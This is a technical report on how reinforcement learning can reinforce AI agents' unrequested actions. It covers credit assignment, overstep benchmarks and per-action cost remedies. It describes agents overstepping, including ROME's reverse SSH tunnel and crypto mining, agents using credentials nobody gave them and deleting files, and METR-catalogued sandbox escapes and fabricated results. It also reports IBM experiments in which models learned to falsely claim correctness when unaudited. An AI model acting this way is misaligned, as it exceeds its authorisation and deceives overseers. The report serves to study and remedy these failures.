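# Training methods that keep reinforcement learning from rewarding AI agents' unrequested actions

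## How rewarding only the final result reinforces extra actions

In reinforcement learning, a language model attempts a task, a program or a person scores the attempt, and an update to the model's weights makes the choices in high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers first used this to tune single answers and then to train long chains of mathematical reasoning. Since early 2024, according to the survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), they have also used it to train agents, which are language models that carry out a task by issuing actions (tool calls, commands, file edits) and reading the results.

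An agent asked to fix a bug may also reformat a neighbouring file, make a backup, delete a directory that looked like clutter, or log in to a database with a password nobody gave it. Anything the user did not ask for is an unrequested action. Whether it is a fault depends on the scope of the request, meaning what the request permits, explicitly or by implication. A backup is usually within the scope, but logging in with a password nobody gave the agent is outside it.

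Developers usually score an agent only on its final result, which leaves out any unrequested actions it took along the way. To address this during training, they can subtract reward for every action, penalise the model for diverging from an older copy of itself, have a second model judge each step, estimate what each action contributed to the result, or build training environments that reward respect for limits. Training can reinforce an extra action for two quite different reasons, and which remedy helps depends on the reason.

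### From one score to every action

A run (also called a trajectory or rollout) is one complete attempt at a task, from the first action to the last. The policy is the model seen as a rule that gives each possible next action a probability, based on everything that has happened in the run so far. Under an outcome reward, the run receives a single number at the end. In *Harnessing Uncertainty* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), every step before the last receives 0, and the last receives 1 for success or 0 for failure. Outcome rewards are practical because often nobody can check an agent's work until the agent has finished, but a program can then run the tests. *GEAR* (2026) describes outcome-based training as a standard approach for language-model agents for this reason.

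Policy-gradient methods turn the score into a change of weights:

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t A(s_t,a_t)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ is the weights, $J$ is the expected reward, $s_t$ is the situation at step $t$, $a_t$ is the action the agent took there, and $\pi_\theta$ is the policy. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta$ points in the direction that makes the action more likely. $A$ is the advantage, or how much better things went than expected. The update raises the action's probability when the advantage is positive and lowers it when the advantage is negative.

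Some algorithms train a second network to estimate the advantage at each step. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, does without one. The agent makes a group of $G$ runs on the same task, and the advantage of run $i$ is its reward minus the group mean, divided by the group's standard deviation:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

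Every token in run $i$, and so every action, gets this same $A_i$. As *FIPO* (2026) points out, the credit is uniform whatever each step contributed to the outcome. (The full algorithm also clips large changes and subtracts a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from a reference copy of the model. And as *DAPO* (2025) notes, it averages within each run before averaging across runs, so a token in a long run weighs less than one in a short run. The arithmetic below leaves these details out.)

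Uniform credit is a tolerable approximation for a short answer, but not for agent runs, which typically last 10 to 100 turns or more. Zhang cites one software-engineering set-up in which runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If such a run fails because of one wrong tool call at turn 3, the dozens of correct actions after it receive the same penalty. If a run includes a needless or forbidden call at turn 3 but still passes its tests, that call gets the same positive advantage as the sixty actions that completed the task.

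### A failing import script

Suppose an agent is asked to repair a data-import script that keeps failing, and it succeeds with probability 0.60 if it makes only the repair. It could also take one of three extra actions. Reformatting an unrelated file would leave the probability at 0.60 (a neutral extra action). Using a database password it found in a neighbouring file would let it test against the live data and raise the probability to 0.90 (a useful overstep). Copying the data before changing anything would occasionally save a botched attempt and raise the probability to 0.63 (a useful precaution).

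Let $q$ be the probability that the agent takes the extra action, and $p$ its chance of success when it does. The expected reward is $J = q\,p + (1-q)\cdot 0.60$. Writing $z$ for the log-odds of $q$, the quantity that training actually nudges, gives

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(p - 0.60)$$

So the expected push on an extra action is proportional to how much the action changes the success rate. GRPO's division by the standard deviation changes the size of the push but not its sign. The last column of the table gives the expected push on the log-odds of the extra action from one group of eight runs, per unit of learning rate, when the agent takes the action half the time.

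| Extra action | Chance of success | Difference | Expected push |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting an unrelated file | 0.60 | 0 | 0 |
| Using the password it found | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.15 |
| Copying the data first | 0.63 | +0.03 | +0.014 |

The first row is zero because the agent reformats the file in failed runs as well as successful ones. Every action in a successful run gets a positive advantage, and every action in a failed run gets a negative one. In a very large group with a success rate of 0.60, these advantages are +0.82 and −1.22. Of the runs with reformatting, 60% succeed and 40% fail, so the two contributions (0.49 up, 0.49 down) cancel. The common complaint that outcome reward "reinforces everything" in a successful run is therefore correct for single updates but not on average.

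"Neutral" here refers only to the reward. Deleting a user's old notes also leaves the import tests at 0.60, so on average outcome reward neither encourages nor discourages the deletion.

### Accidental reinforcement

An action with an expected push of zero can still spread, most simply by luck. For example, a group of eight runs on the import script might have five successes and three failures. The mean reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.484, so each success has an advantage of +0.775 and each failure has −1.291. The agent happens to reformat the unrelated file in four of the runs, three successes and one failure. The advantages for reformatting add up to 3 × 0.775 − 1.291 = +1.03, and those for leaving the file alone (two successes, two failures) add up to −1.03. Averaged over the eight runs, the push on the log-odds of reformatting is 0.13. At a learning rate of 1, this would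 raise the probability of reformatting from 0.50 to 0.53. Real training steps are much smaller, but there are many of them.

Given five successes and four runs with reformatting, the opposite draw, in which two of the four succeed, is equally likely (3 chances in 7 each) and lowers the probability of reformatting by the same amount. That probability therefore changes randomly, with no average trend. For a neutral action, the push from a single group of eight has a standard deviation of about 0.18, which is more than the 0.15 that the overstep gains on average. The difference between the two becomes clear over many groups. If the probabilities stayed fixed, a hundred groups would give the overstep a total push of about +15 and leave the neutral action within about 1.8 of where it began.

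The precaution's expected gain is only +0.014 per group, so it takes about 150 groups for the accumulated gain to exceed the noise. In a short stretch of training, an agent can therefore lose a sensible backup habit nearly as easily as it can pick up a pointless formatting one. Using 64 runs per group instead of eight helps by reducing the noise per group from 0.18 to 0.06.

Once a neutral habit has drifted upwards, nothing pushes it back down, and two things help keep it there. If the agent reformats in nearly every run, a group contains hardly any runs without reformatting to compare. *RePO* (2025) notes that when all runs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero. Such a group leaves the agent's habits, good and bad, unchanged. If an agent succeeds 95% of the time, about two-thirds of its groups of eight contain only successes.

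Training can reinforce an extra action through luck, but also because the action is more common in runs where the agent works well. Suppose half of the agent's runs on the import script are careful and half are hasty. Careful runs succeed with probability 0.75, and the agent reformats the file in 80% of them. Hasty runs succeed with probability 0.45, and the agent reformats the file in 20% of them. Overall success is still 0.60, and within either style, reformatting doesn't affect the chance of success. Training favours the careful style, as it should, but this also makes reformatting more common. By the time 90% of runs are careful, the agent reformats the file in 74% of runs, up from 50%.

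At the start of that training, runs with reformatting succeeded 69% of the time and runs without it 51%, so someone reading the logs might reasonably have concluded that reformatting helped. Zhang proves a stronger version of this problem. In his construction, a hidden condition determines which action the agent takes, and every recorded run succeeds. Two worlds can then produce identical logs even though the action raises the expected reward by one half in the first and lowers it by one half in the second. No analysis of text, actions and rewards alone can distinguish these worlds, but restoring the state just before the action and trying the alternative could.

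Extra actions can be reinforced in a third way, because all tasks share the same weights. In some repositories the tests include a formatting check, so reformatting raises the chance of success. An update that strengthens reformatting there can also strengthen it on the import script. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes a mild case of such spreading in its chat models. GPT-5.5 tended to use goblin metaphors in early testing, which the article traces to training for an optional "Nerdy" personality, where the reward had favoured metaphors with creatures. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, that personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, and a feedback loop in training carried the habit into other modes. This is evidence only that habits can spread, since the habit was directly rewarded in one setting, and it was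 a figure of speech rather than an action like running a shell command.

### Earned reinforcement

The +0.15 for using the password, by contrast, arises because the agent succeeds more often with it, not because of luck. Outcome reward measures success, so training strengthens this overstep for the same reason that it strengthens a correct bug fix. Larger groups and longer training average out the noise around the neutral action, but they also make it more certain that the overstep will become more common.

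The reinforcement can start slowly. If the agent uses the password in one run out of a hundred, only about 8% of groups of eight contain such a run, and the factor $q(1-q)$ makes the expected push about 25 times weaker than at one run in two. An overstep that never occurs gets no reinforcement. But the push grows as the action becomes more common, so an overstep that stays rare for a long time can still become frequent later.

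IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes experiments that follow this course. A team led by Pin-Yu Chen used reinforcement learning to train models in four small environments, each with a planted loophole. In one, a model had to answer questions and then report whether its answers were correct. When audits were rare, models learned to claim their answers were correct whether or not they were. The models found this exploit by chance, but they used it more and more because it earned a reward every time nobody checked. The exploits also carried over to new tasks, so earned reinforcement in one task can lead to accidental reinforcement in another.

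Call reinforcement accidental when the action does nothing for success on the task at hand, and earned when it strengthens the action because the action works. A better estimate of what each action contributed cures the accidental kind, since the right estimate for reformatting is zero. It does nothing against the earned kind: the right estimate for the password is +0.30, and a perfect estimator would deliver that number more reliably than GRPO does. To stop the overstep from growing, developers have to change what the reward measures, or restrain the policy by some other means. (A penalty in the reward brings a complication of its own, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify a small penalty when every run succeeds.)

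The precaution of copying the data first is also unrequested, and it also earns reward. Measured by reward alone, it is just a weaker version of using the password. A remedy that suppresses all extra actions will probably suppress the backup first, since 0.03 is much easier to outweigh than 0.30. Only the scope of the request distinguishes the two actions, and the outcome reward contains no information about scope.

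### ROME: mining and tunnels during training

Telling the two kinds apart is easy with invented probabilities but hard in a real training system, as the best-known incident shows. It involved ROME, an open-source agent that an Alibaba-affiliated team built on a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters and trained largely on software tasks. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident, which reached the news in March 2026 with Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026).

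Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from a research team's training servers, including attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining. The team first suspected a misconfiguration or an outside break-in, but the violations recurred at irregular intervals across multiple runs. The team therefore matched the firewall's timestamps against its own records and found that the traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and executing code. The model logs showed the agent starting the relevant calls. In the most striking instance, it opened a reverse SSH tunnel to an outside address, a connection started from inside the network that lets an outside machine in past any filter on incoming traffic. The team also found that GPUs meant for training had been used for mining. No prompt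 had asked for the tunnel or the mining, and the tasks didn't require them.

By the team's account, these actions were unrequested and well outside the scope. Their cause is less clear. The team calls them "instrumental side effects of autonomous tool use under RL optimization" but reports no test of that claim. The report doesn't compare how often the agent mined before and after reinforcement learning, or how often runs with and without mining succeeded.

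ROME's reward was positive only when a run passed all its unit tests, so it had no term for network traffic or diverted GPUs. The team trained ROME with a variant of REINFORCE, an older policy-gradient method, rather than GRPO, and divided each run into chunks that typically end in a tool call. Each chunk gets the final reward multiplied by a discount factor, which is smaller for chunks further from the end. Every chunk of a successful run therefore gets some positive weight, and that would have included any chunk with a mining command. But the discount also mildly discourages wasted steps. With a discount of 0.95 per chunk (an illustrative value), an import agent that reformats a file and then finishes can expect 0.57, against 0.60 if it finishes directly. If mining took extra chunks and didn't help pass the tests, this rule should on average have made it rarer. Noise, spread from other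 tasks or some unnoticed benefit could still have kept it going.

Reinforcement learning may also have had little to do with the incident. A commenter on the LessWrong post *The first confirmed instance of an LLM going rogue* pointed out that the account appears in the report's data chapter, before the training chapter, and that the misbehaving agent may have been one of the stronger models that generated example runs for ROME to imitate. The report's wording is ambiguous. It introduces the incident as something that arose while the team was generating runs, but then refers to reinforcement-learning traces. Another reader, replying to a post in *sfv's Shortform* on the same forum, suggested that the agent had installed a malicious software package. An agent already inside the cloud has little use for a reverse tunnel, which would be very useful to an attacker outside it. The team's log-matching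 doesn't rule this out, because installing a package is also a call that the agent starts.

The LessWrong discussion includes a second-hand follow-up statement attributed to Alibaba. According to the statement, the agent was asked to investigate abnormal processor use on a server and simulated a miner to create a suspicious process to examine, all inside an isolated sandbox with no external effects. This is hard to reconcile with the report, which describes a tunnel to an outside address. If the statement is right about the task, the mining was a misguided attempt to do the job, and any reinforcement it received could count as earned if the tests happened to accept the result.

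ROME is decent evidence that an agent in a training system can act far outside its task even when the reward has no term for those actions, though this evidence would be weaker if a malicious package caused them. It isn't evidence that the reward strengthened those actions. Showing that would require the rate of mining at successive checkpoints and the pass rates of runs with and without mining.

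## What counts as an unrequested action and how it is measured

ROME's mining would be easy to count, but most extra actions are harder to classify, because people object to them on different grounds. Besides being unrequested or out of scope, an action can be unnecessary, meaning that leaving it out wouldn't lower the chance of success, or harmful, meaning that it leaves the user or someone else worse off. An agent oversteps when it takes an out-of-scope action, whether or not the action does harm. These properties come apart on the import script:

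| Action | Requested? | Helps the task? | In scope? | Harmful? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting an unrelated file | No | No | Doubtful | Rarely |
| Using the password it found | No | Yes | No | Not if the agent only reads |
| Copying the data first | No | Slightly | Yes | Rarely |
| Deleting the user's old notes | No | No | No | Yes |
| Running the repaired script, which still has a bug that overwrites good records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

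The last row is a mistake that even an agent with perfect respect for limits could make. The password row is an overstep, though it may do no damage. In an everyday example from *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a user asks which emails she could delete, and the agent deletes some itself. The emails turn out to be promotions, so the deletion does her no harm, but the agent made a decision that was hers to make.

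Measuring only damage would miss many oversteps. Zhang and colleagues built 91 pairs of tasks that differed only in whether the out-of-scope action would directly harm safety or privacy. Agents overstepped in 17.9% of runs where it would and 20.8% of runs where it wouldn't, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.12). Over a third of all the oversteps the researchers recorded came from tasks without direct harm.

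### Writing the boundary down

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, define an overstep precisely enough for a program to check. Let $A$ be the set of actions that the prompt authorises, explicitly or implicitly. An action $op$ is "overeager" if

$$op \notin A \;\wedge\; \left(\Delta\Sigma^{\text{write}}_{op} \neq \emptyset \;\vee\; \Delta\Sigma^{\text{read}}_{op} \cap R_{\text{sensitive}} \neq \emptyset\right)$$

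Here $\Sigma$ is the state of the environment (files, processes, network connections, git objects), and the two $\Delta$ terms are what the action changes and what it reads. $R_{\text{sensitive}}$ is a predefined list of sensitive places, such as SSH keys and shell history. So the action must lie outside what the user authorised and either change something or read something sensitive.

Deleting the old notes clearly meets the definition. Opening the file that holds the password meets it only if that file is on the sensitive list. Copying the data also changes the environment's state, so it would meet the definition if $A$ did not include it. Whoever writes the task therefore has the hard job of deciding what belongs in $A$.

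In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) divide the boundary into four parts: the data the agent may access, the tools it may use, the scope of the task, and how long it may keep working. An agent repairing the import script would cross the data limit by reading live customer records and the tool limit by using an administrators' database client. It would cross the task limit by also rewriting the export script, and the time limit by leaving a job that reruns the import every night. Unlike Qu and colleagues, they count unauthorised reads of ordinary material. In their opening example, an agent drafting a follow-up email searches a manager's mailbox for extra detail.

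Cao and colleagues found that data violations were the most common kind and peaked between 20% and 50% of the way through a run, while task and time violations came mostly between 60% and 80%. A training method that concentrates on the last few steps of a run would miss many of the data violations.

Benchmarks also differ on reads and failed attempts. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), a benchmark of office work, counts only successful writes. Caldwell, Harley and colleagues (2026), in *ScopeBench*, count a forbidden call even if the server rejects it. Suppose the import agent logs in with the password and only reads a few rows. This would not count under the office benchmark's rule, but it would be an overstep under the other definitions. If the password had expired, the attempt would still count under ScopeBench's rule. So rates from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable, even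 for the same agent.

### Oversteps where a permitted route exists

Qu and colleagues built OverEager-Bench, a test set of 500 coding scenarios, and collected about 7,500 runs on it. In one scenario, a user casually asks the agent to tidy a directory of five files. Two are rubbish, two belong to the project, and the fifth is the only copy of the production credentials. A program checks each run for listed violations, using a log of shell commands, the agent's own record of its tool calls, and snapshots of the files before and after. The team admitted a scenario only if a scripted cautious agent triggered fewer violations than a scripted reckless one.

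The measured rate of unrequested actions depends on whether the prompt states what the user consented to. In a pilot, Qu and colleagues ran each of 76 scenarios twice, with and without this statement. When Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used the model GLM-4.6, it overstepped in 0.0% of runs with the statement and 17.1% without it. With Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 3.9% and 15.8%. Without the statement, the agent has to infer what the user would allow instead of checking its actions against a list. A training method that works only when the prompt spells out the limits may therefore have taught the agent only to follow the list.

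The direction of this effect is more trustworthy than its size. The 76 scenarios were a hand-picked pilot, and one of the rates without the block was 21.1% with one random seed and 6.6% with another. When the team varied four other features of the scenarios at once, the effect for GLM-4.6 shrank from 17.1 points to 2.6.

The software around the model made a larger difference. Agents overstepped in 5.4–27.7% of runs in the three permissive frameworks (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and Google's Gemini CLI), but in only 0.2–4.5% in OpenHands, an open-source framework that asks before continuing. Sonnet 4.6 went from 27.7% in Claude Code to 1.1% in OpenHands, while the largest gap between two models in the same framework was 15.9 points. Task completion was no worse in OpenHands (74.8%, against 69.9–73.5%), although its figures leave out runs that timed out. Anyone who measures a model before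 and after training therefore has to use the same framework both times, because the effect of a software change could outweigh that of the training.

Zhang and colleagues started from 44 documented cases of agents exceeding their instructions and expanded them into 286 tasks, from software to healthcare. For each task they specified the instruction, what counted as completing it, and which actions were out of scope. Their test environment doesn't block those actions, since being able to delete a file doesn't mean the agent is allowed to. If the agent asks, a simulated user answers. They ran four models in three frameworks at two levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 6,864 runs. Agents overstepped in 19.2% of runs, ranging from 10.5% for the best configuration to 26.6% for the worst. Reasoning effort made almost no difference (19.3% at low, 19.1% at high). A human reviewer agreed with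 the automated judge on 97 of 100 runs.

Agents overstepped more often under ordinary pressures, such as a vague instruction or a tempting item next to the task, than when malicious instructions were planted in the environment (23.5% against 17.6% on matched tasks). Training an agent only to resist planted instructions would not address the more frequent cause of oversteps.

*Task Success Is Not Enough* tests agents on 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and tickets. Eleven models produced 2,211 runs, of which 15.2% contained an unauthorised write. The paper's headline figure is that 12.8% of successful runs contained one. This includes runs on 45 deliberately ambiguous tasks, which all count as successful because the agent should ask a question and there is no goal to check. On the other tasks, 4.1% of successful runs contained an unauthorised write.

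Cao and colleagues built 648 tasks, each with a permitted route that was adequate but laborious and a tempting shortcut that was forbidden, and collected 25,207 runs from 13 models. Overstep rates reached 60.5%, but the team designed the tasks to provoke oversteps. An automatic check passed a task only if at least two of eight trial runs took a shortcut, and people reviewed the tasks that repeatedly failed this check. The results are useful for comparing agents, but not for estimating how often an agent would overstep in ordinary work.

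At least one run completed the task without an overstep on 86.18% of the tasks analysed. On another 5.43%, agents succeeded only in runs with an overstep, and on the rest they never succeeded. Most of the oversteps were therefore avoidable. However, a human check of 20 tasks found the permitted route fully sound in only 14.

### Tasks with no permitted route

ScopeBench, by Caldwell and colleagues, has 30 security-testing tasks in which the agent has to recover a hidden code but can't do so without breaking the stated limits. In one task, the agent tests a helpdesk portal through an ordinary user's account and may not change who owns a ticket. The code is in a ticket that user can't see, but the agent could use an internal function to reassign the ticket to itself. An agent that respects the limits tries to read the ticket, fails, and stops.

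A submitted code proves a violation, but without one, the agent may have stayed within the limits or broken them and still failed. Eight models made 1,440 runs under stated limits, and the submitted codes revealed 227 violations. A judge model read the full records of the remaining runs and flagged 331 more. In 46 of those, the agent had obtained the code by a forbidden route but not submitted it. The judge tended to over-flag. An expert checked 100 runs without a submitted code and found that the judge had missed no violations, but that 14 of the 50 runs it had flagged contained none.

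The share of runs that stayed within the limits ranged from 34.4% for Sonnet 4.6 to 86.7% for Trinity, an open model that could complete only 12.2% of the tasks even without limits. Caldwell and colleagues regard the violation rates as an upper bound on how often the same agents would violate the limits if a permitted route existed. That is plausible, but they haven't yet tested tasks with such a route.

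Even when an agent's limits are written down, people disagree about which actions exceed them. Five annotators agreed unanimously on only 68 of 100 runs in the set used to calibrate the judge. A claimed improvement of a few percentage points could therefore be smaller than the disagreement about the labels.

| Benchmark | What counts as an overstep | Permitted route? | Runs with an overstep |
|---|---|---|---|
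| Qu and colleagues | Unauthorised change or sensitive read | Yes | 0.2–27.7% |
| Zhang and colleagues | A listed action for each task | Yes | 10.5–26.6% |
| *Task Success Is Not Enough* | Unauthorised successful write | Yes (sometimes only to ask) | 5.5–25.9% |
| Cao and colleagues | A listed call crossing any of four limits | Yes, for most tasks | 2.9–60.5% |
| Caldwell and colleagues | Any attempted call beyond the stated limits | No | 13.3–65.6% |

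(Ranges are across models or combinations of model and framework.)

### Capability and oversteps

Across the 13 models that Cao and colleagues tested, those that completed more tasks also overstepped more (r = 0.858). But after accounting for model family and task type, successful runs were no more likely to contain an overstep than failed ones (odds ratio 1.02, p = 0.82). These run-level data don't support the explanation that oversteps make agents successful, which would imply that a remedy always reduces performance.

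Much of the correlation comes from models that complete few tasks. Llama 4 Maverick overstepped in 2.9% of runs, but it completed only 26.9% of its tasks. Among the six models that completed over 90%, the overstep rate varied from 43.4% to 60.5%. Zhang and colleagues found no correlation across their 24 configurations, where three of the four models completed about 95% of tasks. In ScopeBench, Opus 4.8 scored 10 points higher than Sonnet 4.6 on capability and stayed within the limits 35.6 points more often. Incapable agents have fewer opportunities to overstep, but among capable agents, capability does not reliably predict how often they overstep.

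The figures from Cao and colleagues also suggest that an outcome reward would reinforce oversteps on their tasks only by accident. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded in 92.8% of its runs without an overstep and, by subtraction from their published rates, in about 91.8% of its runs with one. Like reformatting the unrelated file, these oversteps don't seem to increase the reward. The comparison isn't clean, because the team removed the forbidden steps from the record before a model judged success, and the two groups of runs may differ in other ways. On ScopeBench, by contrast, only runs that overstep would earn an outcome reward. A method that estimates each action's contribution more accurately could therefore look excellent on the first benchmark and not help on the second.

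### Incidents outside benchmarks

All of these rates come from artificial tasks. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, lists 44 cases in which agents in practice took steps clearly against the user's intention. METR collected them for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, an assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes some of these agents as escaping sandboxes, gaining extra privileges and fabricating results. METR scores each case for deception and for overreach, which its *June 2026 Progress Report* defines as how far the agent "knowingly" went beyond its intended scope. An agent that carelessly deletes the wrong notes would score low on overreach, although most benchmarks would count the deletion as an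 unrequested action.

METR's catalogue of incidents can't show how often they happen, because nobody knows the number of runs in which one could have happened. The incidents aren't a representative sample either. METR took 18 from its own evaluations, choosing the most interesting of over 100 solutions that it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, and METR believes that most of these happened in real use. But 21 of the 24 are from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect how much Anthropic publishes more than how its models behave. Two cases came anonymously from two companies, and METR can't rule out worse incidents that companies missed or didn't disclose.

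For the same reason, a shorter list after a change in training wouldn't show that the change worked, since people might have run the agents less or looked less carefully. The list does show that capable agents overstep outside purpose-built tests. Incidents like these can also become test cases, as they did for Zhang and colleagues.

### Four measures for a training remedy

A fair test of a remedy has to report four measures. The side-action rate is the share of runs with at least one out-of-scope action. Task success is the share of runs that complete the task, and clean success is the share that complete it without any out-of-scope action. The fourth measure, useful precautions kept, is how often the agent still takes permitted protective steps, such as copying the data or asking the user, when they would be useful.

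The import script shows why three measures aren't enough. Suppose using the password is the only overstep, the copy adds 0.03 to the chance of success with or without it, and the agent decides on each independently. The agents below are invented:

| Agent | Side-action rate | Task success | Clean success | Copies data first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 77% | 31% | 50% |
| After training on outcome reward alone | 95% | 90% | 3% | 60% |
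| Untrained, but abandons half its tasks at once | 25% | 38% | 15% | 25% |
| After a remedy against all extra actions | 5% | 62% | 57% | 5% |
| After a remedy against oversteps only | 5% | 63% | 59% | 60% |

Task success alone would favour the agent that nearly always uses the password, while the side-action rate alone would credit the agent that gives up for halving its oversteps. Clean success, the share of runs that complete the task without an overstep, shows both problems. It has to be counted directly from the runs, because multiplying task success by the share of clean runs would give 38% for the first agent instead of 31%. The product is too high because oversteps and success tend to occur in the same runs here.

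The last two agents are almost identical on the first three measures. Reliably distinguishing 57% from 59% would take roughly 15,000 runs of each agent, but a few dozen runs would be enough to show that one of them has stopped making backups. The benchmarks above focus on the first three measures. The closest they come to the fourth is a count by Zhang and colleagues, who found that agents asked the user questions before finishing in 31.8% of runs.

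Both remedies also lower task success, from 77% to 62% or 63%. Much of the original success depended on a password that the agent had no right to use, so the 60% that it achieves by the repair alone is a fairer baseline than 77%.

Giving up also happens in practice. Cao and colleagues tried a framework in which the model plans before it executes. For one Qwen model, the overstep rate fell from 61% to 8%, but the success rate among clean runs, those without an overstep, fell from 94% to 23%. The share of all runs that were both clean and successful therefore dropped from 37% to about 21%.

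The test also has to use tasks like those the agent will face. Zhang and colleagues stopped runs after 35 turns, while training runs on software tasks can average 64. Most of these benchmarks check for actions listed in advance, so training against the same list might only shift the agent's oversteps to unlisted actions. Even a narrower measure, such as OpenAI's evaluation of destructive actions, needs to be paired with a measure of task success, because an agent can avoid destructive actions by abandoning its task.

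### Why fewer tool calls don't mean fewer oversteps

The number of tool calls is an imperfect substitute for the side-action rate, but developers can count calls without knowing the scope. The two are related because every call is an opportunity to overstep. If each call had an independent 0.5% chance of being out of scope, 16% of runs with 35 calls would contain an overstep, compared with 39% of runs with 100 calls.

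The risk of an overstep varies from call to call, and overstepping is often the shorter route. Suppose the import agent needs 20 calls to repair the script from test files and 14 if it uses the password to look at the live data. If training raises its use of the password from 50% to 90% of runs, the agent oversteps far more often, yet its average number of calls falls from 17 to 14.6.

A single call can also do all the damage. In Qu and colleagues' tidying scenario, Claude Code deleted every file in the directory, including credentials, which takes one command. A careful agent would make more calls, because it would list the files, open the unfamiliar ones and ask about the credentials. Zhang and colleagues found oversteps in 14.0% of the runs in which the agent consulted the user before finishing and 21.6% of the others. Consulting may not be the cause of this difference, since careful agents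 may ask more often. But training an agent to make as few calls as possible would discourage it from asking.

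## Charging a cost for each action

The simplest remedy is to make every action cost something. The developer subtracts a fixed amount $c$ from the reward for each action in the run:

$$R = S - c\,n$$

Here $S$ is 1 if the run completes the task and 0 if it doesn't, and $n$ is the number of actions. A program can calculate the penalty by counting actions, so nobody has to define the scope of the request or pay for a judge. The drawback is that the penalty is the same for copying the data as for logging in with a password nobody gave the agent.

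### The break-even rule

Under a per-action cost, an extra action has to earn more than it costs. On the import script, where the repair alone succeeds with probability 0.60, the expected push on an extra action that changes this probability to $p$ becomes

$$\frac{dJ}{dz} = q(1-q)(p - 0.60 - c)$$

Training therefore makes the action more common only if the action raises the chance of success by more than $c$. The table gives the last factor, the net gain from each extra action, for three values of $c$.

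| Extra action | $c$ = 0.02 | $c$ = 0.10 | $c$ = 0.35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting an unrelated file | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.35 |
| Copying the data first | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.32 |
| Using the password it found | +0.28 | +0.20 | −0.05 |

A cost below 0.03 removes only the reformatting. Above 0.03 it removes the backup too, and only above 0.30 does it remove the overstep. (GRPO can lower these break-even points, because it can magnify a small penalty when every run succeeds.)

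Outcome reward alone lets the frequency of reformatting drift, while a cost for each action steadily pushes it down. At $c$ = 0.02 the push is weak, about −0.009 per group of eight against noise of 0.18, so the trend takes roughly 400 groups to exceed the noise. But the push also operates in groups where every run succeeds. A small uniform cost is therefore a reasonable fix for accidental reinforcement.

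Raising $c$ to deal with the password also penalizes the repair, which consists of actions too. If the repair takes 20 actions, a cost of 0.30 per action adds up to 6, against a task reward of 1. An agent that attempts it gets −5.4 on average, while an agent that stops at once gets 0. Attempting the repair is worthwhile only if $20c$ is less than the success rate of 0.60, so $c$ must be below 0.03. In general, if a task needs $n$ actions and has a success rate of $p_0$, the cost can be at most $p_0/n$. For a run of 64 turns with the same success rate, the limit is about 0.009. A cost above 0.30 would be low enough only if the repair took a single action.

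A charge just above the limit is worse than no charge. At $c$ = 0.04, a 20-action repair is worth 0.60 − 0.80 = −0.20, but a 21-action run with the password is worth 0.90 − 0.84 = +0.06, so the overstep is the only way of doing the task that scores higher than doing nothing.

These figures apply only if using the password adds an action to the run. If it instead shortens the run from 20 calls to 14, its advantage over the plain repair is $0.30 + 6c$. Raising $c$ then makes this kind of overstep more attractive, and no value of $c$ removes it.

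### Counting from the shortest success

Researchers have mostly studied action costs as a way to save time and money on tool calls. One method, by Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Model to Act Efficiently*, removes the incentive to give up. Their method, OTC, compares the number of calls in a run, $m$, with the fewest calls in any correct run that the model has made on the same question, $n$. When $n$ is above zero, the GRPO version of the reward simplifies to

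$$R = S\,\sin\!\left(\frac{\pi m}{m+n}\right)$$

A correct run with the fewest calls gets 1. If one call is enough, a correct run with two calls gets 0.87 and one with three gets 0.71. A similar cosine formula applies when a correct run needed no calls. Because the efficiency term multiplies $S$, a failed run gets 0 however few calls it made. When Wang and colleagues added the two terms instead, the model earned more reward by making fewer calls without answering correctly, which is the giving-up problem from the break-even calculation.

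The experiments used Qwen models, open models from Alibaba with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, trained to answer questions with a search engine or solve maths problems with a code interpreter. The largest reduction in tool calls was on a set of factual questions, where the 7-billion-parameter model's average fell from 3.28 calls to 1.04, a 68.3% drop, while its accuracy went from 44.9% to 44.6%. Results for the smaller models were less consistent. On the same questions, the 3-billion-parameter model lost 4.8 points of accuracy with one training algorithm and gained 4.0 with another. In maths, the 1.5-billion-parameter model halved its calls on the 2024 AIME, an American competition with 30 problems, while its score fell from 23.3% to 20.0%, a difference of only one problem.

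Some of the drop in tool calls on search questions may come from the prompt rather than the reward, because Wang and colleagues also changed the search prompt to say that the model need only call tools when necessary. They didn't change the maths prompt, and calls on maths questions still fell by 41% to 67%.

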